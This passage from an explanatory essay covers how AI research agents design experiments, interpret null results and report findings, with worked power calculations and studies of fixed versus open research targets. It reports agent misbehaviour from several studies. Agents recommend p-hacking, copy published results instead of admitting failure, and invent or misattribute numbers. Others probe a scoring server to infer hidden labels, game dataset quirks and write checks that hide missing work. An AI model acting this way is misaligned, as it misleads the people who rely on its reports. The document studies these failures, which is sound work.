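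Meta staff use an agent to help interpret A/B tests, experiments that show different versions of a product to different users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that "in a number of sessions" the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. Some users had asked it to find any week with a significant result, or a valid reason to drop an inconvenient date. These users didn't ask for misconduct by name, but they made clear what result they wanted. The report doesn't give the total number of sessions, so the frequency of such recommendations is unknown.

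An agent can also favour an expected answer when nobody asks for one. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code and Codex both recognised this every time. When the folder also contained the original paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the published result instead of reporting that they couldn't reproduce it.

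*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined two case studies and found no significant reward hacking, meaning attempts to get a high score with an unsupported result. The researchers read the raw model output and the code. They found five cases in which subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results, but the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft.

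The evidence doesn't support the general claim that newer agents often p-hack unprompted. In Alizadeh and colleagues' standard runs, agents reached verdicts about as cautious as those of human teams. But the evidence does show that an agent may need very little encouragement to p-hack, and that a user can provide that encouragement unintentionally.

### What a fixed decision rule would have prevented

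If the researchers had required four of the six policy estimates to be negative and significant, and had used a separate script to apply that rule to Claude Code's results, the instruction to favour the hypothesis could have changed the verdict only by changing the estimates. The estimates hardly changed, and none of the 11 standard runs whose plans contained a decision rule had found support for the hypothesis. So most of the 18 supporting verdicts would probably have disappeared.

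The rule also has to specify which estimates count. If it only requires "a significant negative effect", an agent with ten such estimates can choose any of them as its main result. A significance threshold alone would have been useless in the searches that Asher and colleagues prompted, because the agents were looking for any estimate that passed it. To prevent this, the rule must fix the outcome, the data and the main model as well as the threshold, as pre-registered decision rules are meant to do.

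Such a rule need not restrict exploration. Daley and colleagues let their agent look anywhere when it is debugging an experiment, and the agent once traced a strange result to double-counted data in ten minutes. But a decision to launch a product should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration that the team fixed before the experiment began. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added afterwards, and experiments extended after someone had seen the results.

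## Why a null result cannot be read without a stated problem

A decision rule can stop an agent from announcing an improvement on weak evidence, but a change that fails the rule may still be useful. An experiment has a null result when it finds no detectable effect or improvement. Automated pipelines produce many more null results than successes. Karpathy's loop, for example, discarded about 680 of its 700 changes, and the scores alone are not enough to determine why each one failed.

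### Five explanations for "no improvement"

Suppose the agent working on the question-answering system changes how the search step ranks passages. The new version gets 350 of 500 questions right, the same as the original. There are at least five possible explanations, and telling them apart requires writing something down before the run:

| Explanation | What to write down beforehand | What would point to it |
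|---|---|---|
| The change has no effect worth having | The smallest effect of interest | The data rule out an effect that large |
| The effect is too small for this test to detect | The smallest effect of interest, the number of questions and runs, and the chance of detecting that effect | The data are compatible with an effect that large |
| The code is broken | A check that the change is active, such as whether the order of the passages differs from before | The check fails |
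| The metric can't register the effect | A change already known to help, and how far it should move the metric | The known change doesn't move the metric either |
| The test is of the wrong thing | The question, the decision that depends on it, and the conditions in which the change should help | Those conditions are missing from the test |

If nobody states the problem before the experiment, the agent can choose how to explain a null result after seeing it. It can blame a small sample if it favours the idea, or record the idea as a failure if it is ready to move on.

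*FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover published findings. It sorts their failures into similar types, including using a different method, studying a different question, writing faulty code, using too few samples, and running the right experiment but misreading the data. Ding and colleagues report that few research agents check whether their experiments are large enough, and that single runs with no estimate of variation are widespread.

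### What 500 questions can rule out

Suppose each version answers its own random set of 500 questions and both score 70%. The standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 percentage points. A 90% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 90% of the time. Here it extends 1.645 standard errors either side of zero, or about ±4.8 points. The result therefore rules out a 10-point improvement but leaves a 2-point improvement open.

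Whether this counts as a negative answer depends on how large a gain the owner needs. If the new ranking means rebuilding the whole document index, the owner might want a gain of at least ten points, and the data show that the change isn't worth it. If the change is free and the system answers a million questions a day, a gain of two points would mean 20,000 more correct answers daily, so the experiment is inconclusive for that owner.

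The power of a test is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A rise from 70% to 72% is only 0.7 standard errors, while significance at the 5% level requires 1.96. The test would therefore detect the rise only about 11% of the time. The number of questions each system needs for 80% power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true accuracies. For 70% and 72%, this comes to about 8,100.

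| Smallest effect of interest | Verdict from equal scores on 500 questions each | Power to detect a rise that large | Questions per system for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Ruled out | 96% | 290 |
| 5 points | Only just ruled out | 43% | 1,250 |
| 2 points | Left open | 11% | 8,100 |

The result only narrowly rules out a five-point effect. If the new version had got two more questions right, the interval would have extended past five points. Even if the two versions were equally accurate, their scores would be close enough to rule out a five-point effect less than one time in ten.

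These figures assume separate sets of questions. Giving both versions the same questions is more precise, because a question that is easy or hard for both no longer adds noise to the comparison. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains, the precision then depends on how often the two versions disagree, not on how hard the questions are. If they disagree on 10% of the 500 questions, the interval shrinks to about ±2.3 points and the power to detect a 2-point rise increases to about 29%. Reaching 80% power takes about 2,000 shared questions, so 500 are still too few to settle whether a 2-point effect exists.

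When results vary between training runs, the number of runs can matter more than the number of questions. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compares a new training method with four existing ones. In one environment, a test with five seeds per method found no significant difference, but a test with fifteen found a significant difference from all four. If the existing methods' worst-case results had been 1.5 times the new method's, the test would have had 33% power with five seeds and 84% with fifteen. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim based on 0 successes in 14 attempts, because the same training method's success rate ranged from 0% to 86% across five seeds.

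Sometimes a test can't detect anything. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tests whether models that train on their own output learn to solve problems they could never solve before. With one baseline evaluation, a trained model needed at least 7 correct answers in 128 attempts for the test to count a problem as newly solved. Pooling eleven baseline evaluations reduced the minimum to 2, but the highest count any trained model reached on a previously unsolved problem was 1.

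### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no difference, so a small or noisy experiment will usually leave that assumption standing. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that there is a difference large enough to matter, and requires the data to reject it. The usual version, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists, uses two one-sided tests:

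1. Before the experiment, choose a margin δ, based on the smallest effect of interest.
2. Test whether the data reject a true difference of −δ or lower.
3. Test whether they reject a true difference of +δ or higher.
4. If both tests reject at the 5% level, declare the systems equivalent within δ.

This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval lies wholly between −δ and +δ. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.)

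*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends using an equivalence test alongside the ordinary significance test. Together, the two tests can classify an effect as large enough to matter, real but negligible, or unresolved.

Researchers can't derive the margin from the statistics. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what result would change someone's practice or make them pursue an idea further. In one example, a drug halves a muscle's force and researchers want to know whether acidity is the cause. Earlier work suggests that pH would have to fall by about 0.3 units to halve the force, so they could set a cautious margin of 0.1. If the measured change is reliably smaller than 0.1, acidity alone is unlikely to explain the loss of force.

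Researchers who choose the equivalence margin after seeing the data can easily pick one wide enough to find equivalence. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language models that differ in how they route text through their components. Five pairs are equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, a measure of prediction error, and all ten are equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

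Showing that two methods are equivalent also takes more data than many researchers collect. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examined a comparison of two training methods with two runs each. The average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but an equivalence test could not establish that the true difference was below 0.01. Given how much the runs varied, the test had about a 3% chance of succeeding. An 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if the two methods were exactly equal.

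Similarly, a test with 500 separate questions per version can never establish equivalence within two points near 70% accuracy, because the confidence interval is always too wide. To have an 80% chance of establishing it, an agent needs about 9,000 questions per version, or about 2,100 in total if both versions answer the same questions and disagree on 10% of them. These figures assume that the versions are equally accurate, and they rise steeply as the true difference approaches the two-point margin. An agent with a small test set should usually report an inconclusive result.

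### When the code is at fault

These calculations assume that the code does what the idea requires. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models tried to train a small language model to a set level of performance in as few steps as possible. Over 153 runs, most models found similar ideas, but the weaker ones rejected whole families of ideas after one seed or treated their own crashes as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice missed out on row normalisation, a useful technique, because of its own scaling bugs.

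The stronger models tested borderline results on more seeds and retried failed ideas when the rest of the training method changed. Claude Opus 5 retuned one setting under a new method and set a new record. Everyone had agreed on the target in this task, but a fixed metric doesn't by itself make a null result easy to interpret. A null result applies only to the version of the idea that the agent tested, combined with the rest of the program at the time.

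*DAGLoop* (2026) describes a system that separates two questions: whether the experiment ran properly, and whether its result met a threshold declared beforehand. The system makes a repair after a failed run, but revises the design or the expected effect if a valid run misses the threshold. This prevents a crash from counting against an idea. But code can also finish without implementing the idea, so the plan needs a check specific to the change. In the ranking example, the agent could confirm that at least some questions now get their passages in a different order.

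Even correct programs for the same idea can perform differently. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote fixed descriptions of ideas for improving a classifier and had language models code each one several times independently, for a total of 3,048 attempts on 31 tasks. In most attempts, the same language model wrote the program and judged, in a separate blind review, whether it was faithful to the description. Among programs it judged faithful to the same description, accuracy typically had a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

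Part of that spread is noise from small test sets. In a typical case, twelve programs scored between 86.25% and 87.50% on the same 160 test items, a difference of two items. But programs that did better on one part of the data also tended to do better on another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.68), so some of the differences were real.

Suppose an idea raises accuracy by one point on average, but the gain varies between implementations, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. About one implementation in six would then show no gain, even with unlimited test questions. Averaging five implementations would reduce the chance of seeing no gain to about 1 in 80. A single failed implementation is therefore much weaker evidence against the idea than against that implementation.

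The opposite error also occurs. Ning and colleagues chose the program with the best development score and compared it with fresh codings of the same idea. They used two coding set-ups, one with a tight limit on the model's calls and one in which an agent could edit more freely. When they judged each idea by the average of five codings, the results on the final test were:

| Set-up | Gain of the chosen program over the baseline | Gain of fresh codings of the same idea | Difference |
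|---|---|---|---|
| Limited calls | 0.48 points | 0.10 points | 0.38 points |
| Freer editing | 0.80 points | 0.35 points | 0.45 points |

A few tasks account for much of these differences, and the median difference per task is only 0.02 or 0.03 points. In the freer set-up, among programs judged faithful to their descriptions, removing one task cuts the average difference from 0.33 to 0.01. The study's main tests also found no clear benefit from judging ideas by five codings instead of one. So the study gives good evidence that codings vary, but not that this variation does practical harm when choosing ideas, at least for the four kinds of idea and the small tabular datasets it tested. Most of the same team also wrote the Discovery Certification Protocol, a method for auditing agents' claims of discovery.

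### Positive controls

A positive control is a test on a case where the effect is known to exist. If the experiment misses a known effect, its failure to find a new one is weak evidence that the new one is absent.

A positive control, which is a change already known to have an effect, can reveal that a metric cannot detect that effect. Suppose the agent measures only retrieval recall. Recall depends only on the search step, so changing the model that writes the answers cannot affect it. In the invented figures given earlier, switching to a smaller writing model lowered accuracy by two points and left recall at exactly 80%. Testing thousands more questions would not have revealed the drop in accuracy. If the agent had first switched to a writing model known to be better, the unchanged recall would have shown that the metric could not detect differences between writing models.

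The control has to go through the same measurement as the effect under study. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment on AI agents that found a difference of 0.000. In a simulation, the statistical test had 99.8% power to detect a large effect, but the effect had been inserted directly into the outcome scores. The simulation showed that the test worked, but not that a change in the agents' behaviour would have affected the scores. For this reason, the paper does not call the 0.000 difference a well-powered null result.

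Planting effects in the scores is still useful for comparing statistical tests. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) simulates a defence by making a random set of attacks fail in every run of one group. For one agent, a test using six runs per group found a planted 3-point effect every time and a 2-point effect 75% of the time. A standard test with one run per group found the same effects 30% and 13% of the time. For the same agent, a third test, designed to give a stronger guarantee, found no planted effect of up to 10 points, so a null result from it would have been almost uninformative.

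*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* includes a control that does go through the real measurement. Besides the models it found to be equivalent, it tested one with a different routing method, whose loss was 0.033 lower (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041). The measurement could therefore detect a difference just above the 0.03 margin. Detecting a difference ten times as large would have been much weaker evidence that the measurement was sensitive enough near that margin.

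A positive control can also fail for reasons unrelated to the method it checks. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests methods for finding where a language model represents particular concepts. Its control removes a direction inside the model that should matter for predicting a concept's word. In one of four settings, removing the direction hurt other predictions more than the prediction of that word in 93% of cases. In another, this happened in 19% of cases. The study used the control only in the remaining two settings, where this never happened. The method detected the known effect 79% of the time in one of them and 100% in the other.

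A whole research agent can have positive controls too. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a system that tests hypotheses about medical images. Its benchmark includes hypotheses that the data should support or refute, as well as some with too few patients and some that the data can't address. When the data should have supported the hypothesis, the system produced the correct type of evidence in only 58% to 65% of runs, depending on its configuration, because all the code had to work from start to finish. If such a system fails to confirm a new hypothesis, a researcher should check the code before rejecting the idea.

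### A sound experiment on the wrong question

An experiment can be large, correctly coded and sensitive, and still not test what matters. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent tested an adjustment on data where there was little to correct, which made the null result largely predictable. A reviewer reproduced the numbers, but that couldn't fix the problem. The question-answering agent would make a similar mistake if it tested a spelling corrector on 500 correctly spelled questions. The test would reliably show no effect on those questions, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether the corrector helps users who make typing errors.

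A problem statement identifies the people and conditions the change is for, so the agent can check in advance whether the test contains enough cases in which the change could help. If only 1% of the questions contain a spelling mistake, a perfect spelling corrector can add at most one percentage point to overall accuracy.

### Two research questions with no standard for an answer

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, provides a more detailed example of agents misreading null results. In a method they call shadow evaluation, they give an agent the main question of a strong unpublished paper, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as conference reviewers would. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

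The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The task in the second was to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes "materially worse" on new, unlabelled data. The detector had to use something specific to that type of model, and the agent could inspect the model's internal workings.

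Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It had $3,000 for model usage, separate GPU credits, internet access and six days, including a one-day extension. It could delegate work to other agents, get reviews from one that saw only the finished paper, and use three outside AI review tools. Its instructions were to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless another agent judged that it had explored enough.

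The graders rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6. The agents ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help, so engineering was not the problem. The graders also found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents then abandoned most of those hypotheses after small tests, often on artificial data. The personality agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five. After an early null result, it also dropped its planned main claim that traits would carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained. The detector agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but never fundamentally changed direction again. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, so rejecting ideas quickly left them with the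 least interesting ones. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The detector agent concluded from a handful of failed signals that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap" and a kind of proof by example. Nguyen also wrote that, from experience, the signals the agent had tried don't work. The individual null results may therefore have been correct, but the agent was wrong to treat them as evidence about every possible signal.

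A claim that something is impossible usually needs an argument that covers every case. The same paper also claimed that a detector can't notice a change that affects only the relationship between inputs and correct answers. This follows from logic, because an unlabelled batch of inputs would look the same before and after such a change. The agent had no comparable argument about internal signals. Its AI reviewer pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't show that such signals were absent in general, but the agents mostly responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

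Both agents had a research question but no agreed standard for settling it. The detector task didn't specify how large a drop in accuracy counted as "materially worse", which real datasets the detector had to work on, or how much evidence would justify giving up on a signal. A written standard could have required the agent to test each signal on several real datasets, with enough data to detect a 10-point drop in accuracy, and to limit any negative conclusion to the signals it had tested. The agent's broad claim would clearly have violated that standard.

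It's less certain that such a standard would have produced a better paper. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test one, and their agents ignored several explicit instructions, including those on exploration time and paper length. The task also required a paper and didn't let the agents report that they had no answer, which may have encouraged a negative-results paper. The team attributes the failures to poor judgment and a lack of creative problem-solving, though some members prefer other explanations, such as the agents becoming locked into an early belief.

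The researchers found no significant reward hacking, and the agents tended to replace attractive claims with negative findings, so cheating doesn't explain the result. Some of the team thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. But even an agent that honestly reports every failed test can misjudge what those failures mean.

The team repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and also reported a negative finding from experiments that were too small. It did use a real dataset whose contents had shifted, which the first agent had hardly done.

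The evidence is limited to two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches, and no human researchers attempted the questions with the same time and budget. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time. The study therefore can't show how often agents make this mistake, but the leap from a few failed signals to a general claim is visible in the paper itself, regardless of the graders' taste.

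### Null results missing from the literature

Research agents also learn from published work, where null results are scarce. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that this leads AI systems to overestimate how often ideas succeed. The paper defines the null result gap for a body of literature as

Δ = (share of published hypotheses presented as successful) − (share that are true or replicate).

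In psychology, a large project replicated about 36% of 100 studies. If the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful, the gap between reported success and replication is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan puts the gap at about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and describes all three figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

These figures may be too high because they count every failed replication as a false hypothesis. A failed replication is itself a null result, and the replication may have been too small or have differed from the original in some important way. There is more direct evidence that null results go unreported. One study of social-science experiments, cited by Chauhan, found that the publication rate for null results was 40 percentage points below the rate for strong ones. The gap was even wider, at 60 points, in how often researchers wrote up their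 results at all.

An AI research system could make the bias worse at several stages. A literature search on a hypothesis tends to find papers that support it, a language model may summarise mixed evidence too confidently, and a judge model may reward a clear, positive story. Chauhan multiplies the bias by 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 for these stages, or about 2.18 in total. The multipliers are assumptions loosely based on research into related biases, and nobody has measured them in a working AI research system, so the total illustrates how small biases could compound but doesn't estimate the actual effect.

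Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control temporarily weakens it. Early papers reported many positive results, but a large replication across many laboratories found little support for the theory. A system that retrieved only the early papers could propose new treatments based on it without inventing any facts.

Chauhan proposes databases of null results that AI systems can search. Each entry would include the hypothesis, protocol, outcome, effect size, confidence interval, any pre-registration and the source. The interval is especially useful because it lets later researchers apply their own smallest effect of interest. If the interval were ±4.8 points, a researcher who needs a 10-point gain would have reason not to pursue the idea, but one who needs a 2-point gain could still try it.

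Recording more null results won't help if the entries claim too much, or if agents ignore them and repeat the failed experiments. If the detector agent's general conclusion entered a database of null results, later systems might avoid internal signals that nobody had tested. So the proposed entries should also record which versions of the idea the researchers tried, how they checked the code, and whether the experiment detected a known effect.

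## Results when people fix the target and when the goal is left open

Automated research can go wrong even when the target is right, because an agent can still misreport its numbers, write faulty code or abandon a good idea too early. One way to estimate how much the choice of target matters is to compare tasks where people fixed the target with tasks where agents had more freedom. Agents have done much better on the fixed-target tasks, but those tasks also differ in other ways, including who measures the result.

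### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The target was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (P_student − P_teacher) / (P_ceiling − P_teacher),

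where P_student is the performance of the strong model trained with the weak teacher's help, P_teacher is the teacher's own performance, and P_ceiling is the strong model's performance when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. Agents sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. On a dataset of chat preferences, nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four existing methods.

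The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. Agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test data served as validation data, and some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. For the five examples they were least sure about, agents also worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

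On two other datasets, agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. The most common answer to a maths question was often the correct one, and agents could run the coding answers to see which worked. The team therefore used only the chat dataset for the search and kept the others for testing the ideas it produced. The best idea worked on both maths and coding, while another worked only on maths. A third test, in Anthropic's production training system, produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. So the agents found methods that work beyond the original dataset, but not reliably. Besides supplying the metric, people picked a dataset on which it was hard to game, and they improved the results by giving each agent a different research direction.

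In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). With public benchmarks as targets, the agents' best methods significantly reduced the misbehaviour and largely preserved the models' general abilities. Anthropic cautions that these evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that the team didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

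### Training a small language model in fewer steps

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model efficiently. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a version in which competitors try to reach a set validation loss in the fewest training steps. They may change the optimiser (the rule that updates the model's weights) and related settings, but not the model or the data. Over two weeks, Claude Code and Codex did about 10,000 runs. The best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

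The agents drew heavily on techniques that people were publishing at the time, and staff intervened about 100 times. Early on, staff had to explain that the goal was to keep improving on each new record, not just to beat 3,500 steps. The instructions had said so from the start, so the agents misunderstood the goal even with a written numerical target.

Prime Intellect later ran the larger comparison of 18 models, this time without internet access. To claim a record, an agent had to train its model eight times on fixed seeds. A script the agent couldn't edit accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the official 3.28. A method would pass that margin by luck alone about once in a thousand tries. The company had tightened the rules because agents in earlier runs had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

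The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, or 82% of the way to the record. GPT-5.5 got 8% of the way, and GLM 5.3 produced no valid improvement. These are each model's best results. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, which is far too little to explain Claude Fable 5's lead of more than 500 steps over the other two models, since all three had the same target and the same checker.

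### Proofs that a computer checks

In Lean, the target is a theorem written as a formal statement, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. Ding and colleagues call formal proof the purest case of research in which an outside verifier, not the model, judges the results. Formal proof also avoids the winner's curse, because a valid proof is equally certain however many attempts failed before it.

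People can fix the target long before anyone searches for a proof. For example, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how people wrote a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main library. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A prover, human or machine, then has to prove that exact statement.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things that still need checking outside the kernel: a file can add axioms that assume part of what it should prove, it can leave gaps marked "sorry", and its formal statement may not match the conjecture in the title. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, but a person has to judge whether the statement is the right one. A mistranslated statement is like a metric that doesn't measure what the researcher intended. Many mathematicians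 can compare a formal statement with a famous conjecture, but if an agent has just invented the conjecture, there may be no accepted version to compare it with.

### Failures with a fixed target

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five highly rated machine-learning papers and removed each paper's new method, but kept its data, scoring scripts and baselines. An agent running GPT-5 then tried to beat the baselines. It succeeded in only 1 of 15 runs and completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks on average. People had chosen every metric, so the low success rate can't be due to the agent choosing a poor target. The team describes the agent as impatient, poor at managing its time and overconfident in weak ideas. GPT-5 is an old model, and newer ones would probably do better, but the result shows that an agent can still do research badly when people give it a good metric.

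A correct result can also rest on a false explanation. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes an experiment in which coding agents tried to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 attempts with the main model and 4 of 8 with two other models, the agents got a result that looked correct, but their reasoning was wrong and failed when conditions changed. All eight attempts would have passed under a metric that scored only the answer.

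The question-answering agent could make the same kind of mistake. It might find that fetching 20 passages instead of 5 raises accuracy and conclude that the model benefits from more context, when the real reason is that the first five passages were often duplicates. The gain would be real, but the wrong explanation would lead the owner to fetch 40 passages when removing duplicates would work better. The physics paper proposes testing agents where the standard method is known to fail, to see whether they notice.

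### Follow-up papers for working scientists

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested each of nine agents on unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the follow-ups and specified what each had to achieve to succeed. The agents had the original code and data, internet access and no time limit. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, assessed the 135 submissions for integrity, completeness and whether they met the scientists' success conditions. None met every requirement, 114 failed the integrity check, and only one was complete.

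The goals were only partly open. The agents could read the success conditions in advance, and in about half of the problems they had to beat a baseline on a defined metric. The other problems had no single metric. In one, for example, the agent had to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, so it had to work out which experiment would answer the question.

Most of the integrity failures were in the reporting. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not done. Only two submissions presented hard-coded numbers as computed results.

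The agents also seem to have invented few of the unsupported numbers outright. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, hand-labelled a sample of numbers from 18 of the submissions and found 53 that the agents' records didn't support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agents' files, but for a different experiment, metric or run. One paper reported that a method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a step's running time in seconds. Others reported a single seed's result as an average, or credited the new method with the baseline's result. The remaining six had no source in the files, although the agent may have calculated some of them without saving the result. Allowing for how the team drew the sample, about four in five unsupported numbers were real values reported as something else.

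The score of zero out of 135 also reflects strict grading, because a submission failed if it missed a single item. Each submission had about 18 integrity items. If an agent had a 90% chance of passing each one independently, it would pass all 18 only 15% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's submissions passed 98% of their integrity items and 84% of the items on deliverables and success conditions.

The pass rate also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, 12 passed the integrity check, compared with 6 under the original judge, GPT-6 Astra. Astra had graded its own work and may have favoured it, but Claude also found the OpenAI agents' submissions the cleanest, which eases that concern.

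Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs to see what had gone wrong. In 58, the agent relied on checks that were too weak. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but only reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. In 21, it replaced the required work with something smaller or easier. Claude Fable 5, for instance, wrote a program to check that its experiments were complete. The program took its list of experiments from the launch script, which left out four that the agent had planned, so the program reported that all 41 were done.

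### Papers on questions the agents chose

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more freedom. Its set-up, ResearchArena, produced 117 papers. Each agent got only a computer-science topic, such as computer vision or operating-system design, along with short guidelines and limited computing power. It chose its own hypothesis and the criteria that would confirm or refute it.

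An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference. Reviewing agents that could also inspect the code and logs scored them 0.85 points lower. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top venue. Their own inspection found these problems:

| Agent | Paper contradicts its files | False references | Too few experiments | Departs from its plan |
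|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% |

All three agents were free to set their own targets, yet Kimi Code's papers contradicted their files 15 times as often as Codex's. That freedom alone can't explain the unsupported results. Codex stayed accurate partly by attempting less. It planned about six experiments per paper, against 13 for Kimi Code, and often presented its work as a pilot study. Faster processors didn't raise its scores, so limited computing power probably wasn't the only reason it had so few experiments.

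In both case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary.

### Sorting the failures by cause

The failures fall into four groups, though one submission can belong to several:

| Cause | When people fixed the target | When agents had more freedom |
|---|---|---|
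| Wrong target | Agents exploited quirks in the maths and coding datasets (Wen and colleagues) | Agents shrank or replaced the task in 21 of 64 runs (Lee and colleagues) |
| Invented or unsupported results | Little opportunity, because an outside program computed the score | Numbers contradicted the records in 85 of 135 submissions (Lee and colleagues) |
| Faulty code | Scaling bugs made a useful technique look useless (Prime Intellect) | A faulty check hid four missing experiments (Lee and colleagues) |
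| Weak judgement | Weaker models rejected ideas after one seed (Prime Intellect) | Half of the papers had too few experiments (Zhang and colleagues) |

Unsupported results and weak judgement appear more often than wrong targets in these studies, partly because of what the researchers looked for. Lee and colleagues supplied the success conditions, so the agents had fewer chances to choose a bad target. Zhang and colleagues chose to check integrity, not novelty, and didn't count papers that used an unsuitable metric. Fei and colleagues did look for replaced metrics, and their judge model flagged them in 68% of runs. None of these figures measures the share of all failures that a better target would prevent.

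One fault can also lead to another. If an agent plans to run ten seeds, runs nine, and still reports ten in its paper, it has both departed from its plan and made a false claim. Fixing the metric would not prevent either error.

### Why the comparison does not isolate the target

The biggest confounding factor is who measures the result. In the weak-to-strong project and the NanoGPT search, people fixed the target and a program outside the agent's control scored the results, much as Lean's kernel checks proofs. In *Into the Unknown*, people also fixed the success conditions, but the agents measured and reported their own results, and most of the integrity failures were in those reports. Outside measurement may therefore explain much of the success that people attribute to a fixed target.

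Open tasks also tend to be harder. Prime Intellect ran one version of its first NanoGPT search in which every idea had to be new. The metric was the same, but Claude Code and Codex could no longer improve on the baseline. The need for new ideas could therefore also explain many of the failures on open tasks.

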